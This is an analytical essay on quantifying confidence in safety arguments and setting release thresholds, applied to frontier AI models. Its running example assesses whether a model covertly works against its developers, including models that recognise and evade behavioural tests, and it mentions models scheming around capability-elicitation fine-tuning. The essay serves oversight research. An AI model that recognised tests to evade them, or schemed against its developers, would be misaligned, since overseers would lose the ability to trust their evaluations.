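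The experts might have missed, for example, that the technique can give very high confidence in a hazard log (the record of a system's known dangers) written and checked by incompetent engineers. The technique assesses the log partly on whether its author and checker are independent, whether they attended training, and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get full marks, because that record is information about their competence.

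### Whether judging soundness first solves the problem

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby argued in reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques calculate confidence in unsound arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors must find an argument sound before they assign any number to it.

This deals with the worthless proof, because assessors would not accept a sub-claim with support of 0.05 as true and would stop to repair the argument. But soundness is a yes-or-no verdict, and a sub-claim that only just passes may barely lower the average. If 20 sub-claims have confidence of 95 per cent and another has 70, the average is 93.8 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one sub-claim among many. They expect assessors to notice a low figure like the 70 because the method records confidence at every step, but a reader who sees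 only the final figure could not.

Their answer on dividing sub-claims is weaker. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in each part would be lower than in the whole, as it would be if someone divided one set of tests into ten smaller sets. That is true of dividing evidence, but the example divides the claim, and an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that engineers have dealt with a whole group of hazards must be at least as confident about each hazard in it. Assessors who judged soundness first would probably not get as far as the calculation, since few would accept a sub-claim at 50 per cent. They might if the weaker sub-claim stood at 80 per cent, and the same division would then raise the average from 87.5 to 93.6 per cent.

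Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for separate hazards solves this problem better by weighting each hazard by its share of the risk. If the original two sub-claims each cover half the risk, the ten new ones cover 5 per cent each, and the average stays at 72.5 per cent. However, somebody has to estimate the shares, and all the examples that Graydon and Holloway found with weights for hazards used equal weights.

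The reply works best for the incomplete hazard list. An assessor with 0.1 per cent confidence in the list would reject the argument as unsound. If they continued anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply their confidence in the sub-claims by their confidence in the list. With 90 per cent confidence in the sub-claims, the result would be 0.09 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent if confidence in the list were 85 per cent.

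The order of assessment therefore removes the most absurd results, but the remaining results depend largely on the weights and the multiplication. The order also makes the verdict on soundness more important. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, but they report no experiment on whether different assessors would reach the same verdict.

### A trial on a frontier AI argument

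Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They used a published template for such arguments rather than assessing a real model before release. They chose the method partly because its description was recent and detailed, and partly because its developers claimed it avoided Graydon and Holloway's criticisms.

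The calculation needs a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument. Some of these claims are forecasts, such as that a company would take a profitable model offline within a day if its safety case failed. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They gave the instances 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds.

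They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they matched the frequency of events more closely. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. For example, someone who gave every question a 40% probability would be well calibrated if 40% of the events happened.

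The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber argument would hold up under investigation. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each doubt was only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as a strength of the approach.

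However, consistency is a weak test here. Fifty instances of one model are likely to share its mistakes whatever roles they play. The panel also gave more weight to instances whose answers changed least between rounds, which favours instances that repeat the same error. Graydon and Holloway note that a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable, and seven answers within 11 points of one another are close to that.

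Barrett and colleagues next calculated confidence for a fragment of the argument, using inputs they assumed for illustration. The fragment is the earlier example of taking a dangerous AI function offline within a week, with confidence of 48, 81 and 56 per cent in its three steps. Multiplying these gives 21.8 per cent, but the most cautious bound is zero, because the three doubts add up to more than 100 per cent.

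Multiplying the figures is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby interpret them. An assessor who did not know whether the figures were conditional could conclude only that confidence lies between zero and 48 per cent. This uncertainty comes entirely from the wording of the sub-claims, and the assessor could remove it by asking the people who gave the figures what they meant.

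The trial also showed that these formulas require very high confidence in each component. To reach 95 per cent confidence in a fragment with seven components, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, whether it multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts. An argument with 100 components of the same kind would need about 99.95 per cent in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events. They add that the requirement might be lower for an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim.

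They concluded that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them can improve a safety case. They still recommended that developers assess confidence with techniques like those in Assurance 2.0 and bring in outsiders to look for flaws. They left open whether any practical method could give the very high confidence that the most serious harms would require.

### What practitioners think

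Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive. At most two practitioners mentioned each of Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce an argument's qualitative information to single numbers, and some doubted that the results could be trusted. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities.

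The amount of work may also discourage people from quantifying confidence. One technique in Graydon and Holloway's review needs twelve network nodes and nine probabilities for every step of reasoning, and another needs a diagram of at least 51 elements for every item of evidence. A large safety argument might have thousands of steps and items.

The interviews are no better as evidence of accuracy than the survey by Nair and colleagues, because neither the practitioners interviewed nor the experts surveyed had seen the methods tested against what later happened. Thirteen of the 21 experts expected a technique to improve accuracy, while 13 of the 19 practitioners disliked quantitative methods in general.

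Distrust of numbers is also a poor reason to rely on words alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Their example of misplaced trust in numbers is the space shuttle Challenger. Before its loss, engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway think numbers carry an extra danger, because readers may trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. A developer can reduce that danger by publishing the inputs and reasoning with the figure.

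### How to test a method against known outcomes

Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of test for techniques that quantify confidence. The first is whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results. The second is whether the results are similar when different people write acceptable arguments for the same system. The third is whether systems that receive high confidence later have fewer accidents. The third test is the most important, but it is also the hardest to carry out because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

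Graydon and Holloway found no test against known outcomes for any of the twelve techniques, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer none for their own. The trial by Barrett and colleagues did use known outcomes, but it tested a way of obtaining probabilities, not of combining them.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can create the outcomes themselves. In the common example, a developer could assemble about 200 models, train half of them to work covertly against it, and run the behavioural tests, the audit and the probe on all of them. On the invented figures, about 50 models would pass the tests and the audit but set off the probe. The simplest Bayesian network predicts that around 87 per cent of those 50 would be safe, while the network with test recognition predicts around 72 per cent. Fifty models would usually be enough to tell which network is right. However,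 versions of a single base model might fail together, in which case they would provide less evidence than 50 independent models.

Such a test would suit some methods better than others. A Bayesian network and subjective logic both give a probability to compare with the share of safe models. The developer would first have to convert a Dempster–Shafer belief of 0.86 into a probability, because it is not a forecast of that share. With imprecise probabilities, the range of 0.46 to 0.94 would contain either share, so the test could not show which network was right. For Baconian grades, the developer could check only whether models with more doubts removed were safe more often.

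## From an assessment to a release decision

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a system before anyone has checked the developer's assessment method against known outcomes. It needs a rule for turning the method's output into a decision, and the rule has to account for the consequences of being wrong.

### The release threshold

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that the right decision costs nothing. If p is the probability of S, the claim that the model does not covertly work against its developers, the expected costs are

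release: (1 − p) × L
delay: p × 1

Releasing costs no more than delaying when (1 − p) × L ≤ p, which rearranges to

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the developer should release only if S has a probability of at least 0.75. With L = 100, the threshold is 0.990. In Kaur's equivalent rule, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no more than 1 to L. If the prior odds are even, L = 100 therefore requires evidence that favours safety by at least 100 to 1. If the right decisions also carry losses, L is the extra loss from releasing an unsafe model instead of delaying it, divided by the extra loss from delaying a safe one instead of releasing it.

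The table applies the rule to the common example. The Dempster–Shafer rows use a conversion to probability that Smets proposed, explained below.

| Assessment | Probability of S | Release if L = 3? | Largest L that permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, A and B independent | 0.87 | yes | 6.7 |
| Bayesian network with test recognition | 0.72 | no | 2.5 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.77 | yes | 3.4 |
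| Averaging of A and B, then fusion with C | 0.65 | no | 1.8 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.89 | yes | 8.1 |
| Cautious rule | 0.69 | no | 2.3 |
| Imprecise probabilities | 0.46 to 0.94 | open | 0.9 to 15.6 |

At L = 3, all three methods that give a single number permit release if the behavioural tests (A) and the audit (B) are independent, and none permits it if A and B overlap. The developer would therefore learn more by finding out whether A and B share a cause of error than by debating which method to use. At L = 100, no assessment in the table permits release, so the developer doesn't need to settle either question.

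Choosing L requires a judgement about relative losses, and the people who assess the evidence may not be the right people to make it. They could publish the largest L that permits release and let a regulator or the company's board decide whether the real ratio is higher.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such rough probabilities against people who object to using them at all. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It also considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined disaster would forbid almost anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In the common example, the chance that the model is unsafe is also far from tiny, at 6 per cent even on the most favourable figure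 of 0.94.

### From belief to betting odds

The threshold requires one number, but Dempster–Shafer theory gives S both a belief and a plausibility. Smets's conversion, the pignistic transform (from the Latin *pignus*, a stake or pledge), divides each mass equally among the possibilities it covers:

P(x) = Σ m(Y) / |Y|, over every set Y that contains x

Here |Y| is the number of possibilities in Y. Under Dempster's rule, the belief in S is 0.86, and adding half of the uncommitted 0.055 gives 0.89. Under the cautious rule, its belief is 0.62, and adding half of the uncommitted 0.15 gives 0.69.

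Smets wanted probabilities for decisions because people who bet in any other way can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (2013) derives the equal shares from a further argument about bets, whose main requirement is linearity. If a coin toss will decide which of two belief functions applies, averaging the belief functions and converting the result should give the same betting probabilities as converting each one and averaging the probabilities. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory has to accept this requirement.

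The weakness of equal shares is that they depend on how the assessor lists the possibilities. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates this with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur and so averages each stock's payoffs across them. One stock has the highest average. If the investor splits the first scenario into one with life on Mars and one without, a different stock has the highest average, and learning that Mars is lifeless would switch the choice back.

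Depending on how the assessor divides the possibilities, the transform can give any value from the belief to the plausibility. Under Dempster's rule, that range is 0.86 to 0.92, and the developer would release at L = 3 in every case. Under the cautious rule, it is 0.62 to 0.77, which includes the threshold of 0.75. An assessor who listed seven ways for a model to be safe and only one for it to be unsafe would get exactly 0.75 and could release it. Smets's remedy was to choose the list before converting. Denœux points out that there isn't always a clear basis for the choice, though for a release decision the pair "safe" and "unsafe" seems natural enough.

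The transform can also favour an option that is never better than its rival, as *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) shows. Suppose one option pays £0, £100 or £100 in three scenarios about which nothing is known, and another pays £0, £99 or £100. If someone applies the transform to the distinct payoffs, the first option averages £50 and the second £66. Applying it to the scenarios avoids the mistake.

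The alternative conversion, relative plausibility, assigns S a probability of 0.87 under Dempster's rule and 0.67 under the cautious rule. At L = 3, it therefore leads to the same decisions as Smets's transform. Denœux knew of no argument for using it in decisions, but it matches Pearl's proposal if the prior is even.

### Choosing with a range

With imprecise probabilities, the expected loss of each option is also a range. At L = 3, it is between 0.18 and 1.62 for release and between 0.46 and 0.94 for delay. A developer who follows the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, delays because 0.94 is lower than 1.62.

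The worst-case rule is sensitive to how the developer states the costs. If the range for S were 0.70 to 0.95, the worst expected cost would be 0.90 for release and 0.95 for delay, so the rule would permit release. If the developer instead measured everything relative to delay, release would gain 1 if the model is safe and lose 3 if it is unsafe. The worst expected result of release would then be 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, below the 0 for delay, so the rule would forbid release. With a single probability, both ways of stating the costs lead to the same decision. A cautious developer can require the lower end of the range to reach the threshold, which is equivalent to applying the worst-case rule to results measured relative to delay.

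The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With outcomes measured relative to delay, it would permit release in the common example if the worst case had a weight below about 0.40. The weight expresses the developer's attitude to uncertainty and is not determined by the evidence. Such choices matter a great deal when little is known. Denœux ranked four stocks by five standard rules for complete ignorance, and each stock came first under at least one rule.

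A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one member of the credal set. At L = 3, release is best if S has a probability of 0.94 and delay is best if it has a probability of 0.46, so the developer may do either. At L = 100, delay is best under every member. The rule therefore leaves only one option when L is below about 0.9 or above 15.6, and allows both in between.

### Elga's two bets

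Adam Elga objects to this permissiveness in his argument against ranges. In his example, someone assigns a probability range of 0.1 to 0.8 to a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and Elga offers them two bets in quick succession.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Second bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

The person knows in advance that both bets are coming and will learn nothing about H in between. With a single probability, they would accept the first bet if it was below 0.6 and the second if it was above 0.4, so they would always accept at least one. With the range, the permissive rule makes each bet optional, and they may refuse both. They would then be $5 worse off, whatever the weather, than if they had accepted both. (The loss is a forgone gain, since refusing both bets costs nothing.)

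Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. A person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but then they would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as a single probability. Refusing the first bet could instead narrow their range to 0.6–0.8, so that they would accept the second, but by the same rule, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain. The person could also plan to accept the second bet if they refused the first. Elga objects that refusing the second bet has the same consequences whether or not the first was offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

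*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) shows that the worst-case rule does better if the person thinks ahead. If they have accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it has a worst expected result of −$5. If they have refused the first, accepting the second has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so they would refuse the second too. At the start, they are therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and they accept both bets. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument doesn't work against this rule, but added that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

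In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that the worst-case rule never leads to refusing both bets, as long as the person is certain, among other things, that they will choose rationally later. The permissive rule can allow refusing both even then. Chandler also points out that Elga invites readers to agree with the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, but gives no argument for it.

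Mahtani accepts the premise but doubts the solution. People with imprecise probabilities tend to waver. They might accept a bet and then, on a whim, refuse the same bet five minutes later. They can't predict their second choice, so they can't reason backwards from it. Mahtani thinks that replies based on plans, or on judging whole sequences of choices, may still work.

A company could easily fall into Elga's trap. Suppose a developer whose probability range for S is still 0.3 to 0.7 considers a pilot release that gains 15 if S is true and loses 10 if it is false. It also considers a safeguard that costs 10 if S is true and saves 15 if it is false. Each has a worst expected result of −2.5, so a product team and a safety team judging them separately might reject both. Together, they gain 5 whether or not the model is safe.

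The remedy is for the same people to make both decisions, or to follow a written plan that covers both. Elga's objection to plans assumes that breaking one has no consequences, which would not be true of a company that had published its plan. His argument is also about perfectly rational agents, and he allows that rules for ranges may suit people who are not perfectly rational. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid the permissive rule for a series of related decisions, but a weak reason to stop reporting ranges.

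### When more evidence is worth its cost

The argument for ranges is that they show a developer, before a decision, whether the answer depends on the assumptions. At L = 3, the range of 0.46 to 0.94 shows that it does, and the developer can work out which assumptions matter. If no unsafe model recognises the tests, releasing is right for any prior of at least 0.31, which covers nearly the whole range of 0.3 to 0.7. If 20 per cent of unsafe models recognise them, the prior has to be at least 0.60. In that case, a developer who would release with a prior of 0.65 but delay with 0.55 is relying on a guess about the prior.

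The range also helps in choosing what to study. Showing that at most 5 per cent of unsafe models recognise the tests would lower the required prior to 0.40, which would not settle the decision. The result considered earlier, which favoured S by 10 to 1 and did not depend on test recognition, would settle it by raising the whole range to at least 0.90. At L = 100, the whole range would pass the threshold only after three such results, independent of one another.

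A Bayesian with a single prior can also calculate what a study is worth. In the network with test recognition and a prior of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.72 for delay and 0.85 for release. If the developer could first find out whether the model can recognise tests, the developer would release it only if it could not, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.16. The study is therefore worth up to 0.56 of the loss from a needless delay.

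Repeating the calculation for every prior from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a value for the study between 0.28 and 0.60. Two reviewers with priors of 0.3 and 0.7 would assign S probabilities of 0.52 and 0.85, so they would disagree about releasing the model today, but both should support the study if it costs less than 0.28. A reader who saw only one reviewer's figure would not know that they agreed about the study.

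### What a Baconian grade can decide

A grade of 2 out of 6 is not a probability, so it can't be compared with a threshold of 0.75. There is also no defined rule for whether the grade becomes more or less acceptable as L rises.

A developer could still use a list of doubts to block a release, by refusing to release any model while a rebutting doubt, such as the one raised by the alarm, remains open. Requiring it to remove all six doubts would block every release, because the doubt about behaviour after release is bound to remain open.

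Assurance 2.0 combines a veto of this kind with a threshold, which Bloomfield and Rushby set by balancing confidence against cost. For less dangerous systems, they would accept weaker evidence but still require a sound argument. In the terms used here, L can lower the threshold, but an open doubt blocks release whatever the value of L.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Even after assessors have dealt with every doubt they can think of, the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The full probability is

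P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported risk.

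The same formula works for S. Suppose further evidence brings the calculated probability of S to 0.995, above the threshold for L = 100. If the argument has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and S would then have a probability of 0.5, the full probability is

0.995 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.970

The developer should not release. The guess of 0.5 has little effect, because values from 0.3 to 0.7 give results between 0.960 and 0.980. To pass the threshold, the developer would need to be about 99 per cent confident that the argument is sound. At L = 3, the correction matters much less. With the simplest Bayesian network's 0.87, the developer could still release if the argument had a 30 per cent chance of being flawed.

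Ord and colleagues break soundness down into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. Evidence on the first two is scarce, but calculation errors are common. In studies they cite, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations in hospitals involved a dose error, and roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Research on safety arguments also contains calculation errors, such as those in Bloomfield and Rushby's tables and in Graydon and Holloway's average. For AI, an inadequate model, such as the network without test recognition, is probably a greater worry than a calculation error.

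Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but they note that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the correction can never disappear, because no argument is certain to be sound. They reply that a second, independent argument can shrink it. If two arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, would support the 0.995, both are flawed only 0.25 per cent of the time. The full probability of S is then 0.994, and the developer may release at L = 100. But if both arguments assume that the model cannot recognise tests, and that assumption is their only weak point, both are flawed 5 per cent of the time and the probability returns to 0.970.
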